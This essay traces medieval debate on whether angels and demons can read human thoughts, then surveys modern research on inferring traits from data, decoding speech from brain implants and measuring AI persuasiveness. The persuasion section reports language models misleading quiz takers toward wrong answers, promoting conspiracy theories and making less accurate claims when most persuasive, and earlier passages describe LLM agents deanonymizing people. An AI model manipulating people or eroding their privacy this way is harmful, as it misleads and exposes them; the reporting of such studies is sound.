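Scotus (about 1265–1308) saw no reason why an angel could hide its thinking by an act of will when it cannot hide its essence. Aquinas had partly conceded this in *On Evil*, where he says the will does not put anything in front of a thought. Aquinas's best remaining argument was that a demon knows things only through forms God gave it, and none of these forms matches a free choice.

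Scotus rejected the account of angels' knowledge behind that argument. In *Angelic Nature And Knowledge*, a chapter of a survey of Thomism, the French Dominican Réginald Garrigou-Lagrange (1877–1964) explains that Scotus thought angels can receive ideas from things themselves, although they have no senses. If a demon can learn this way from whatever is in front of it, it can also learn from a person's thoughts.

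In the passages Paiva quotes, Scotus distinguishes seeing a thought from being told it. An angel can know an object by looking at it, by seeing it in the mind of another angel who knows it, or through a stored likeness, but it hears only when another angel's intellect causes the thought in it and its own intellect contributes nothing. A superior angel that is already thinking about something else cannot hear an inferior one, because a created mind can have only one actual thought at a time.

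Scotus can answer the objector by treating speech as a free gift of one's thoughts. An angel can have good reason to tell another its thoughts even if the other could have seen them already. A woman may know from her brother's face that he is going to be married and still be glad when he tells her. So even if angels speak, it does not follow that they can hide their thoughts.

Scotus also held that people can want only what they are already thinking of, so the will can call a thought back but cannot produce the first one. On his view, all thinking begins with thoughts that nobody chooses, such as the man's sudden memory of the insult, and Aquinas's argument applied poorly to thoughts of that kind.

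Scotus held, however, that in this life even a guardian angel cannot put a thought directly into a human mind, but must first cause an image in the person's imagination. Cassian's companion Germanus had assumed that whoever puts a thought into a mind can also see it there. For Scotus, an angel has the natural power to see a thought that it could not have put there directly.

Garrigou-Lagrange summarises Scotus as holding that angels naturally know the secrets of the heart with certainty, but that God refuses this knowledge to the demons. Garrigou-Lagrange opposed Scotus, but the Spanish Jesuit Gabriel Vázquez gives much the same summary. Vázquez reports in *Commentariorvm, Ac Dispvtationvm In Primam Partem Sancti Thomæ Tomvs* (Antwerp, 1620) that Scotus and others thought only God's will prevents angels from knowing these secrets.

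Ockham (about 1287–1347) reached a similar conclusion from his view of concepts. By the time he wrote his *Quodlibets*, a collection of disputed questions, he believed that a concept is just an act of thinking. Aquinas could say that a demon sees the forms in a person's mind but not how the person uses them. If the concept is itself the act of thinking, a demon that sees the concept already sees the person thinking. For Ockham, to speak mentally is to think so that someone can apprehend the thought, and to hear is to apprehend it. He accordingly says that in the ordinary course of nature neither angels nor human beings can hide their thoughts from angels, and that the only reason angels do not see ours is that God does not allow it.

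Rosier-Catach notes that Ockham makes one qualification. If speaking means wanting one listener and not another to see a thought, an angel can show the thought to the first and hide it from the second, just as a man can address one companion rather than another. The comparison is not very convincing, because speaking to one companion does not stop others nearby from hearing.

### Privacy by decree

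In practice the man at supper may be no more exposed on Scotus's view than on Aquinas's. But for a demon to know the man's thought, God would have to show it to the demon if Aquinas is right, and would only have to stop hiding it if Scotus is right.

The man's safety then depends on how firmly God keeps to the rule. Aquinas believed that God normally prevents demons from taking away a person's reason but sometimes allows it. Anyone who accepts this can't easily be sure that God never lets a demon see a thought. The rule may also apply only to demons, in which case good angels might see what people are thinking all the time.

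Jeremiah's verse also becomes harder to explain. Aquinas took it to mean that only God can search hearts by his own power. Scotus and Ockham would have to take it to mean that only God does so, or that only God is allowed to. The verse seems to describe something that sets God apart from creatures, and a power that angels share but are not allowed to use would set him apart less clearly.

On the other hand, a divine decree can protect more than Aquinas's argument does, because God could also hide unchosen thoughts and images in the imagination. Aquinas's argument gave him no clear way to explain why a demon would fail to see an image in a bodily organ, whereas Scotus could say that God had decreed it.

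### From Vienna to the Jesuits

Theologians at the University of Vienna took up the question in the 1390s. Brinzei (2021), in *Nicholas of Anaskilch or Nicholas of Hönhartzkirchen (†1400) on Angelic Cognition*, edits a set of notes on whether angelic spirits can see human thoughts. A student there named Rheinfelden copied them down. Brinzei thinks the speaker was Nicholas of Hönhartzkirchen, a priest and former dean of the arts faculty.

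Nicholas argued that angels can be certain of our thoughts only if God reveals them. Without such revelation, demons guess from effects such as joy or pallor. He added that demons are cleverer than astrologers because they arrange for someone else to take the blame when a prediction fails.

The margins of the notes contain objections, which Brinzei suggests Rheinfelden may have collected at the debate. One revives Germanus's point. A demon can stir up images in a person's imagination, and a thought then follows naturally. Since the demon knows what the images represent, it should know the thought. The notes contain two possible replies. One is that the devil may know thoughts but not affections, because affections are in a person's free power. The other is that the thought may not always follow, since people in ecstasy do not respond to everything that stirs their senses.

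The reply about affections concedes much of what Aquinas was defending, and the other reply depends on ecstasy, which is rare. The man at supper is not in ecstasy, so a demon that showed him his neighbour's sneer could suppose he was thinking about the neighbour and would nearly always be right.

Henry of Langenstein, the leading theologian in Vienna at the time, proposed a compromise. In a remark that Brinzei also prints, he says that the devil might see a man's act of thinking without knowing what the thought is about. The devil might even see that two of the man's concepts differ in kind without knowing what either refers to. Similarly, someone who overhears a foreign language can tell that the words differ without understanding them.

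Langenstein's devil would start out ignorant of what a man's thoughts mean, but he might learn, as people learn foreign languages by listening and watching. If he saw the same kind of thought each time before the man went to the tavern, he could work out roughly what it meant, and he has had thousands of years to practise on other people.

The chapter headings in Vázquez show how many positions theologians had taken by about 1600. He reports that Hervaeus Natalis and Durandus, both Dominicans like Aquinas, thought that angels know what our thoughts are about as well as what they are. He says the common opinion was that angels cannot know the secrets of the heart by nature, but its supporters evidently differed about the reason, since he goes through several explanations, including those of Giles, Henry of Ghent and Aquinas.

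According to Garrigou-Lagrange, Francisco Suárez (1548–1617), another Spanish Jesuit, agreed with Aquinas that angels are created with their ideas, but agreed with Scotus that they can reason step by step. He adds that Suárez thought angels can be mistaken about the features of what they know. If angels get their ideas from God, Suárez could explain the privacy of thoughts as Aquinas did, by saying that angels have no idea that matches a free choice. He would not need to say, with Scotus, that only a decree hides our thoughts. An angel that reasons step by step can also easily get from a blush to a guess about its cause, whereas Aquinas's angels grasp a conclusion immediately in its principle.

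Angelic speech became a leading topic among the Jesuits, and the debate influenced Leibniz, according to a summary of Bernd Roling's history of the subject. In the late scholastic discussions, Simone Guidi finds a model in which God is the only cause and guarantor of communication between minds. If that is right, no mind can reach another by its own power, and God would not need to forbid a demon to look. It would then matter less whether nature or divine decree keeps demons from reading thoughts.

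### Witchcraft and infatuation

The inquisitor Heinrich Kramer used Aquinas's account of demons to explain adultery. His *Malleus Maleficarum* (*Hammer of Witches*), first printed in 1486 or 1487, is a handbook for preachers and judges. In part 1, question 7 (published in English by Standard Ebooks), he asks whether devils can use witches to make people love or hate.

Kramer, also a Dominican, takes from Aquinas the idea that devils inflame passions by moving the humours and bringing up images. He considers the objection that anyone who acts on purpose knows the effect he produces, so a devil that changed people's minds would have to see their thoughts. He replies that the devil learns what people think from visible effects.

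Kramer offers it as a comfort to the virtuous that the devil cannot know a thought for certain when it changes the body only vaguely, and so troubles good people mainly in dreams. When the change is strong, the devil can tell envy from lust by a person's appearance. Kramer leaves open whether the devil can also be certain of the particular circumstances.

Kramer's theory is hard to apply to actual people because it can explain any infatuation, which makes an infatuation very poor evidence of witchcraft. He says one can suspect a witch if a man infatuated with another woman has a beautiful and honest wife, if neither blows nor shame can stop him, or if he feels driven to make long, rough journeys to the other woman by day and night. But many ordinary affairs show the same signs, and Kramer himself quotes Origen's remark that people would lust even if there were no devil. A judge also could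 not see whether a devil had moved the images and humours, since they move inside the lover's body.

Kramer offers as proof a story that the monks of a certain monastery told about their superiors. They said an old woman had bewitched three abbots in succession, killed them, and driven a fourth mad. Kramer says she openly boasted of it and claimed the abbots could not stop loving her because they had eaten her dung. He adds that she was still alive because there was no case on which to try her.

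The theory also affects who is blamed. Kramer says that a devil can chain up a man's reason, and gives the example of a lover whom nothing can restrain. By Aquinas's standard, a man who has completely lost the use of reason does not sin, unless he brought this on himself. So the worse the man behaves, the easier it is to excuse him and accuse a woman.

### Telling a confessor

Ignatius of Loyola (1491–1556), the founder of the Jesuits, used similar ideas to help people examine themselves. His *Spiritual Exercises*, printed in 1548, is a manual for a retreat of about a month under a director. It includes rules for discerning which of a person's inner movements come from God and which from the devil.

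In one rule Ignatius compares the enemy to a military commander who studies a castle and attacks its weakest side. The enemy likewise examines a person's virtues and attacks where he finds the person weakest, much as Evagrius's demons did. Ignatius does not explain how the enemy finds the weakness. Aquinas would say that he does it by watching and tempting people, but the advice to guard one's weakest side would be just as good if the enemy could read minds.

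Another rule compares the enemy to a false lover who courts a married woman or somebody's daughter and wants her to keep it secret. If she tells her husband or father, the lover knows he will fail. The enemy likewise wants a person to keep his suggestions secret, and is very displeased when the person reveals them to a good confessor or someone else who understands the enemy's tricks.

Telling a priest one's thoughts at first seems a strange defence against an enemy who learns from outward signs. If the man at supper tells a priest that he keeps thinking of killing his neighbour, a demon in the room can hear him and learn at once what it might otherwise have spent weeks trying to infer.

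But the demon may already have had a good idea of it, especially if it put the images into the man's mind. Now the priest knows too. Anger has not distorted his judgement, so he can point out that the neighbour has apologised, or ask what will happen to the man's children. A demon that had kept the man's mind on one insult would now have to deal with someone who was not fixated on it.

The defence works only if the listener judges better than the person who confides in him. A friend who was in the market and hates the neighbour too might make things worse, which may be why Ignatius specifies a good confessor or someone with spiritual experience.

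Ignatius also tells people who have been deceived to go back over their thoughts and see how the enemy led them, step by step, from something good to something bad. Elsewhere in the rules, he says that only the Creator can enter a soul and move it without any preceding cause, which is close to Aquinas's claim that only God can move the will from within.

### What Thomists came to teach

By the twentieth century, Thomists taught Aquinas's conclusion with little hesitation. Musings of an Old Curmudgeon (2019), a blog, reprints part of a catechism based on the *Summa*. The catechism teaches that angels know everything that happens in the external world but do not know our secret thoughts, because these depend on our free will.

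Garrigou-Lagrange gives a fuller version in *Angelic Nature And Knowledge*. An angel makes no mistakes about what it knows by nature, because it sees at once a thing's essence and everything that belongs to it. But it can be wrong about whether a particular person is in a state of grace, what someone will freely do, or the secrets of the heart. A demon could not be mistaken about the flush on the man's face, for example, but it could wrongly conclude that he had decided on revenge.

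His reason is that such secrets have no necessary connection with the nature of the soul or with anything physical outside it. He says they are not part of the material world and do not result from physical forces. This explains why a demon could not deduce a man's decision, but not why it could not see the decision once the man had made it.

Garrigou-Lagrange makes that harder to explain by saying that the proper objects of an angel's mind are spiritual creatures, and that an angel's idea of a lion represents every lion that actually exists. Its idea of human thinking would then seem to represent every actual human thought, and more easily, because thoughts are not material. To exclude them, a Thomist has to return to Aquinas's claim that no idea given to an angel covers what a free will does. Scotus had rejected the account of angelic ideas behind that claim six centuries before Garrigou-Lagrange.

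## Machines that infer traits, feelings and thoughts from data

Aquinas's demons learn about people from their faces, their pulses and their past conduct. Software now draws inferences from similar evidence, with behavioural data in place of a demon's long experience. Researchers can also record brain activity, which raises the question of whether they are observing thought itself or still inferring it from signs.

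### Traits from behavioural data

To infer a private trait, researchers usually start with people whose trait they already know. They make a table with a row for each person and a column for each thing people might have bought, watched or clicked on. They then fit a statistical model, which weights each column by how strongly it goes with the trait. When they enter a new person's records, the model estimates the probability that he has the trait.

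Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, inferred personal traits from Facebook Likes, the clicks people use to show they approve of a band, a photograph or a page. They had the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, about 170 each. Their table of this data had 55,814 columns, one for each item people could like, and was mostly empty, so they condensed it to 100 columns or fewer, each representing Likes that tend to occur together. They tested the model only on volunteers they had not used to fit it.

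The model correctly distinguished a randomly picked gay man from a randomly picked straight man 88% of the time. It scored 85% for Democrats and Republicans, but only 60% for whether a person's parents had stayed together until the person was 21, where guessing would score 50%.

Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model had to combine many weak signs, such as a liking for Britney Spears. Liking curly fries was one of the best signs of high intelligence, for no obvious reason. For Aquinas, a good conjecture depends on understanding what a cause tends to do. But the model only finds which likes and traits have occurred together, so it gives no reason to expect the link between curly fries and intelligence to last.

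Even with a score of 88%, the model could be wrong about most of the men it picks out as gay, because only 4.3% of the men in the study counted as gay. Suppose it correctly picked out 80% of the gay men and wrongly picked out 20% of the others, which is roughly what that score allows. Out of 1,000 men, it would pick out 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 others, so only about 15% of the men it picked out would be gay. That might be good enough for an advertiser, but a family that treated the prediction as proof would usually be wrong. Kosinski and his colleagues warn that even an incorrect prediction could endanger someone's freedom or life.

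Two years later, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, compared a similar model's judgments with those of people's friends. The 86,220 volunteers had filled in a 100-question personality questionnaire. The correlation with the volunteers' own answers was 0.56 for the model's estimates and 0.49 for those of their Facebook friends, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed only 10 Likes to do better than a colleague, 70 to do better than a friend and 300 to do better than a husband or wife. The average user had about 227 Likes.

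The friends answered only ten questions about each person, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Success also meant matching people's descriptions of themselves, so a friend who knew that a man was less patient than he believed would have lost marks. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31% of the differences between people. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a review of many other studies that found weaker correlations, ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

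These models record clicks and infer lasting traits, which are closer to what Aquinas calls habits than to thoughts. They do much worse with passing states, so a model might be able to infer that the man at supper is quick-tempered, but not that he is angry tonight. In the 2013 study, the correlation between predicted and reported satisfaction with life was only 0.17. Kosinski and his colleagues suggest that people's answers varied with their mood, whereas their Likes had built up over a long time.

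### Traits from what people write

Language models, the software behind chatbots, can infer traits without a table of Likes. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models pieces of text and asked them to infer facts about the writers. If someone complains online about a late ferry and the price of school shoes, a well-informed reader could make a good guess at where he lives and whether he has children. Language models have absorbed so much text that they can make such guesses about a great many people for little money.

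Staab and colleagues found that two common protections, removing personal details from the text and training the models to behave well, did not work. They also looked at chatbots that try to draw out personal information with harmless-looking questions. Such a chatbot works rather like Cassian's thieves, who scatter sand and listen for the sound of metal, because it chooses what to ask and learns from the reply.

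More recently, researchers have used language models to find out who wrote something. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), they took online profiles whose owners they knew and had a language model remove web addresses, account names and other direct identifiers, leaving interests, institutions and the names of acquaintances. They then gave the profiles to AI agents that could search the web, and found that the agents could identify the owners on their own.

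People who really want to stay anonymous may reveal less than these profiles did. But if an agent can connect a man's anonymous posts with his name, whoever runs it can add those posts to the records they already have. They would still have only what he chose to write down, but they would know much more about his past conduct, which Aquinas thought was a demon's best guide to what a person will do.

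### Feelings from faces

Companies also sell software that is supposed to read emotions from faces. In 2018 Microsoft advertised a program that took images of a face and gave a confidence score for anger, fear, happiness and several other feelings.

The camera records movements of the face, such as a lowered brow or tightened lips. To infer anger from a scowl, the software has to assume that angry people usually scowl and that people who scowl are usually angry. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the published findings, which numbered more than 1,000 according to the Association for Psychological Science, and found both assumptions unreliable. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but how they show anger varies with culture, situation and person. People can also scowl when they are confused or concentrating.

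An objector in *On Evil* raised the same problem about red faces, and Aquinas replied that demons notice differences we miss. Psychologists disagree about whether closer observation would help. Some think each emotion has a typical expression, which people alter by hiding their feelings or following local manners. If so, better cameras and more data might recover the original pattern. Others think no such pattern exists, because an angry person may scowl, smile or open his eyes wide depending on what he is trying to achieve. If they are right, software would need information about the situation as well as the face.

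Later studies give more support to the second group. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent and distinctive expressions. People also judged the emotions in the photographs differently when they knew the scenarios. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence that the Hadza of northern Tanzania recognise the same emotions in faces as people elsewhere do.

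Aquinas believed that each passion has its own movement of the heart and spirits. Barrett and colleagues point out that bodily changes vary from one instance of an emotion to another, as facial movements do. A device that measured only the pulse might therefore have the same difficulty identifying an emotion as a camera that recorded only the face. It would do better if it also had information about what had just happened in the market and how this man usually takes an insult. Even then it would infer only that he was angry, not what he was thinking about his neighbour.

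### Words from the brain

Brain implants come closer to reading thoughts than cameras do. Surgeons place small grids of electrodes in the brains of paralysed people who can no longer speak clearly. When a patient tries to say a sentence, software estimates the intended speech sounds from the activity of nerve cells near the electrodes, and a language model turns those sounds into likely words. Scientific American's *Device Decodes 'Internal Speech' in the Brain* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers decoded imagined speech in two people with spinal injuries.

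As implants improved, researchers began to worry that the devices might pick up words people did not mean to say. The neuroscientist Erin Kunz said her team wanted to investigate this risk (The New York Times, 2025). The team also wondered whether imagining a sentence would tire patients less than trying to say it.

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people who had electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. Three had the muscle-wasting disease ALS and one had had a stroke. Three of the four imagined saying sentences that appeared on a screen, and the researchers used software to try to turn the brain signals into text. They had trained it on up to an hour of each person's inner speech and on earlier recordings of the same person trying to speak.

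Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed one of these four for nearly two years. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, kept a full-time job and communicated about 183,000 sentences through attempted speech rather than inner speech. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that Neuralink has also run a trial in which an implant turned imagined speech into audible words.

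Other researchers record from outside the skull. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which healthy Spanish typists memorised short sentences and typed them inside a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields.

| Study | What people did | Sensors | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunz and colleagues | Imagined saying sentences, from a vocabulary of 50 words | In the brain | 14% to 33% of words |
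| Kunz and colleagues | Imagined saying sentences, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words | In the brain | 26% to 54% of words |
| Card and colleagues | Tried to say sentences, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words | In the brain | Less than 1% of words |
| Dolan | Typed memorised sentences | Outside the skull | 29% of letters on average, 18% for the best typist |

Attempted speech is much easier to decode than inner speech, partly because it produces stronger signals. Card's participant had also provided far more training data for the software. The typists were moving their fingers, so a person watching the keyboard would have identified what they typed more accurately than the scanner did.

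The error rates also depend on language models. Meta's system, for instance, used one trained on Spanish Wikipedia to correct its guesses. These corrections usually improve the result, but they can also produce a plausible sentence that the person never had in mind.

All the people in the table were imagining, saying or typing sentences researchers had given them. Kunz and colleagues also tested whether they could pick up inner speech that nobody had asked for. In one test, a woman memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she remembered them, the researchers could partly tell from her brain activity which arrows she had seen. They could not when she had to remember only one arrow, or when the directions formed a drawing. They concluded that she had been silently repeating words such as "up, right, up".

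In another test, two people counted coloured shapes. The researchers let the software choose only numbers, and made it guess each one separately so that it could not assume they would go up. Its guesses still tended to rise as the people counted. When the software could choose any word, and so had not been told what kind of thought to expect, it picked out far fewer numbers, about one for every two rounds of counting in one person and two per round in the other.

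Finally, the researchers asked people to think about things like a favourite film quotation. The software produced more words than when people tried to clear their minds, but mostly gibberish. The researchers did not publish the few plausible phrases because they could not be sure the phrases matched what people had thought. Checking a decoder requires knowing what the person was thinking, and usually only that person can say. A demon that wanted to learn the bodily signs of calm thoughts would have the same problem, since it could not ask anyone to go through an hour of practice sentences.

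### Keeping inner speech private

Software trained only on attempted speech could also decode some inner speech, so an implant might reveal words its user wanted to keep private. Kunz and colleagues tried two safeguards.

For people who use attempted speech, the researchers trained the software to treat examples of inner speech as silence. This worked well on recorded data, but they had not yet tried it live. It was possible because the brain activity also showed whether someone was trying to speak or only imagining it, even in a man who could move only his eyes.

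For people who use inner speech, the researchers designed the software to decode nothing until the user silently says a keyword. In live tests with one woman, it was 98.75% accurate at detecting whether she had said the keyword. Card's participant also had a privacy mode that stopped the system from recording his data.

With the lock, a person needs one act of will to think the words and another to share them, as Aquinas's angels do when they speak. But the implant still picks up the signal while the lock is on, and the words stay private because somebody designed the software to ignore that signal. This is closer to the privacy by divine decree that Scotus and Ockham described, except that the user has to trust whoever controls the software.

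### Sign, image or thought

Suppose the man at supper had an implant of this kind, and the screen showed the words "I forgive him". In Aquinas's terms, the implant might have detected a bodily sign, an image or the thought itself.

The decoder arguably detected a bodily sign. The electrodes record electrical activity, and the software has learned which activity usually goes with which sounds. A doctor who has learned which pulse usually goes with fear does much the same thing. On this view, even a decoder that never made a mistake would only be extremely good at inference.

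A blush is a sign of shame, but the activity in the man's brain could be a sign of the words he imagines or of what he means by them.

The case for an image rests on a passage about words in *Question Four* of *On Truth*, where Aquinas compares a speaker to a craftsman. The craftsman has a purpose, then thinks of a design, and finally makes the object. The speaker likewise begins with what his intellect is actually considering, which Aquinas calls the word of the heart. He then forms an inner word that has an image of the spoken word, and finally says it aloud.

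Inner speech fits Aquinas's description of the design very well. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, say that people often experience it as a faint auditory image of words. They asked eight people to repeat simple syllables silently, either softly or loudly, and found more activity in speech areas when the inner speech seemed louder. Unlike a sound, a judgement that someone deserves forgiveness cannot be loud or soft. A person can also repeat a syllable without expressing much of a thought by it.

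Kunz and colleagues found that imagining a word produced a weaker version of the brain activity produced by trying to say it. Hearing or reading a word also produced similar activity. In one woman, the software correctly identified words she heard 92% of the time, but words she tried to say only 80% of the time. Detecting the word "forgive" in someone's brain activity therefore doesn't show that they are forgiving somebody, since they may only have heard or read the word.

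The best argument that the implant reads the thought itself starts from Aquinas's claim that a demon cannot see which stored forms a man is using. The implant seems to reveal which ones he is using, since it picks out his words at that moment. Aquinas also says that we usually speak inwardly by reasoning from one thing to another. If the man reasons in words, the words might seem to be his reasoning.

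*The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech*, a review of non-surgical methods, follows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky in defining inner speech as "thinking in pure meanings", which it distinguishes from silently rehearsing sounds. Decoding inner speech in this sense would mean decoding something very like the word of the heart.

The software used by Kunz and colleagues worked from speech sounds, and in most tests the participants were repeating sentences they had read on a screen, which they did not need to believe. Aquinas says that the meaning of a spoken word is arbitrary and depends on the will. A man who imagines saying "I forgive him" may mean it, or he may be rehearsing a lie, remembering what a priest told him to say, or trying out the sentence to see whether he can bring himself to mean it. The words would be the same in each case, and they do not show who "him"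 is.

Kunz and colleagues also point out that scientists disagree about how much people think in language. If the man forgave his neighbour without putting the thought into words, the implant might pick up nothing.

In Aquinas's terms, the implant is probably best described as detecting a bodily sign of an image. That sign is unusually good evidence of the thought, especially when the words come in long sentences and the person has no reason to pretend, but someone could still misunderstand what he means.

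In the *Summa* article that CCEL prints, Aquinas leaves it unclear whether an image formed on purpose is hidden from angels or only hard for them to predict. Kunz's experiments also bear on this question, because the participants imagined the sentences on purpose and the electrodes still picked them up. Choosing to form an image therefore does not by itself hide it, so it is easier to defend the reading that such images are only hard to predict.

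Brain activity can also show whether someone is trying to speak. This is more awkward for Aquinas, because trying seems to belong to the will. He could reply that the activity is an effect of the will, like the movement of a man's legs when he decides to walk. But he could say the same of any decision researchers learned to detect. If they could one day tell a man who meant "I forgive him" from one who was only rehearsing it, Aquinas could still say they had found another bodily sign.

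Someone who believes that thinking is an activity of the brain would say that researchers who decode brain activity had found the thought. The disagreement with Aquinas depends on whether he was right that the intellect has no organ. Better decoding could not settle it, because he already accepts that people always use images when they think.

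## Experiments on whether AI persuades better than people

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence, and that this might have some very strange results. Tadepalli (2026) reprints the post in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and explains one reason for concern, which is that an AI that could not yet act in the world on its own might talk people into acting for it.

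To test Altman's prediction, researchers have to decide which people to compare AI with, what to measure and when to measure it. Someone who moves from 40 to 50 on a scale of agreement may never act on the change, and may be back at 40 a month later.

### Training, prompting and personalization

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position the researchers had chosen. The experiments covered 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

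Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would shift opinions by a further 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training.

To make chatbots more persuasive, the researchers also used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This increased a small model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to about 9, as much as a far larger version of GPT-4o. Many small models can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could probably build a persuasive one.

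Models instructed to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to a person's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which a campaigner draws people out about their own experiences. In general, models that made more checkable claims persuaded more people.

Personalization added much less. The researchers gave some models a person's initial opinion and his reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included details such as age and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than one. But even without these data, a chatbot could respond to whatever the person wrote, such as a complaint about his rent, so the 0.43 points measure only the effect of the extra information.

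The most persuasive models also tended to be the least accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims, mostly with software, and rated 81% of them accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence and 78% when it was given other instructions. False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since a model told to invent information made more false claims but persuaded no better. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones.

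A model can also persuade people of something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models substantially raised belief when they argued for the theory and lowered it when they argued against it. Very large changes in belief were more common when the models argued against the theory, and a later correction undid the effect of arguing for it. When the researchers told a model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

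### Paid persuaders and campaign advertisements

The 2025 study of 19 models had no human persuaders, so it could not show whether AI persuades better than people. Tadepalli cites a review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found AI and people about equally persuasive on average. Results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

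Human persuaders in such studies often had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid their human persuaders a bonus for succeeding. People took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers, while a persuader in a chat window tried to talk them into one of two possible answers. The persuader was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

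Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was only 3.5 points when it argued for the right answer, which most people would have chosen anyway. When it argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose that answer 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right, compared with 55% for people on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

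DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, did less well. It was about as persuasive as the human persuaders overall and did better only at misleading people. This comparison is weaker because the DeepSeek experiment had no human persuaders, so the researchers had to use results from the earlier experiment.

Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. It began about 13 points ahead and lost roughly one point per question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. The decline came mainly when it argued for wrong answers. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards, but this did not happen with human persuaders.

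Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude's confident style helped it. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for a human persuader, and used words such as "completely" more often. They also found that the models repeated the same rhetorical devices more often than people did, which may have made the models' tactics easier to recognise after a few questions.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with political campaign advertisements in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. In the first, some people watched a 30-to-60-second video in which an advocate argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. Others discussed the question with a chatbot. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots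 raised it by 20.3 on average.

The researchers compared chatbots and advertisements directly on only one issue. They had planned a similar comparison on the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so they used an advertisement's effect from an earlier study instead. After adjusting for differences between the two studies' participants, they estimated that effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

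The second experiment tested newer models without an advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 18.7 points and Grok 4, the least persuasive, by 11.8. Instructions to use facts and evidence did not help overall in either experiment, which conflicts with what Hackenburg and colleagues had found. GPT-5 shifted support by 11.0 points with these instructions and by 20.4 with simpler ones. With the simpler instructions, it often urged people to do something, such as sign a petition. People who received such appeals changed their minds more, but GPT-5 may have made the appeals mainly to people who were already being persuaded.

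An advertisement is also a low standard for human persuasion. The video lasted a minute at most and could not answer questions, while a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words in reply to what people said. The comparison may help a campaign decide how to spend its money, but it does not show that AI would be more persuasive than a skilled person in the same conversation.

### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

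Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments included 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. In the first three, the persuaders argued about British policies, including some the debaters had picked as easiest to argue for. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinions on a 100-point scale, and how much further AI shifted them.

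| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 employees of a British fundraising firm | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
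| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last lead comes from a single experiment, while the others draw on several.

The debaters had about eight hours of paid research, and the most persuasive won £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could reread their own conversations, see how far each had shifted the other person's opinion, and see what the AI would have written instead. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. The researchers estimated the persuasiveness of each of the 275 people in the first two experiments, and by those estimates none did better than AI.

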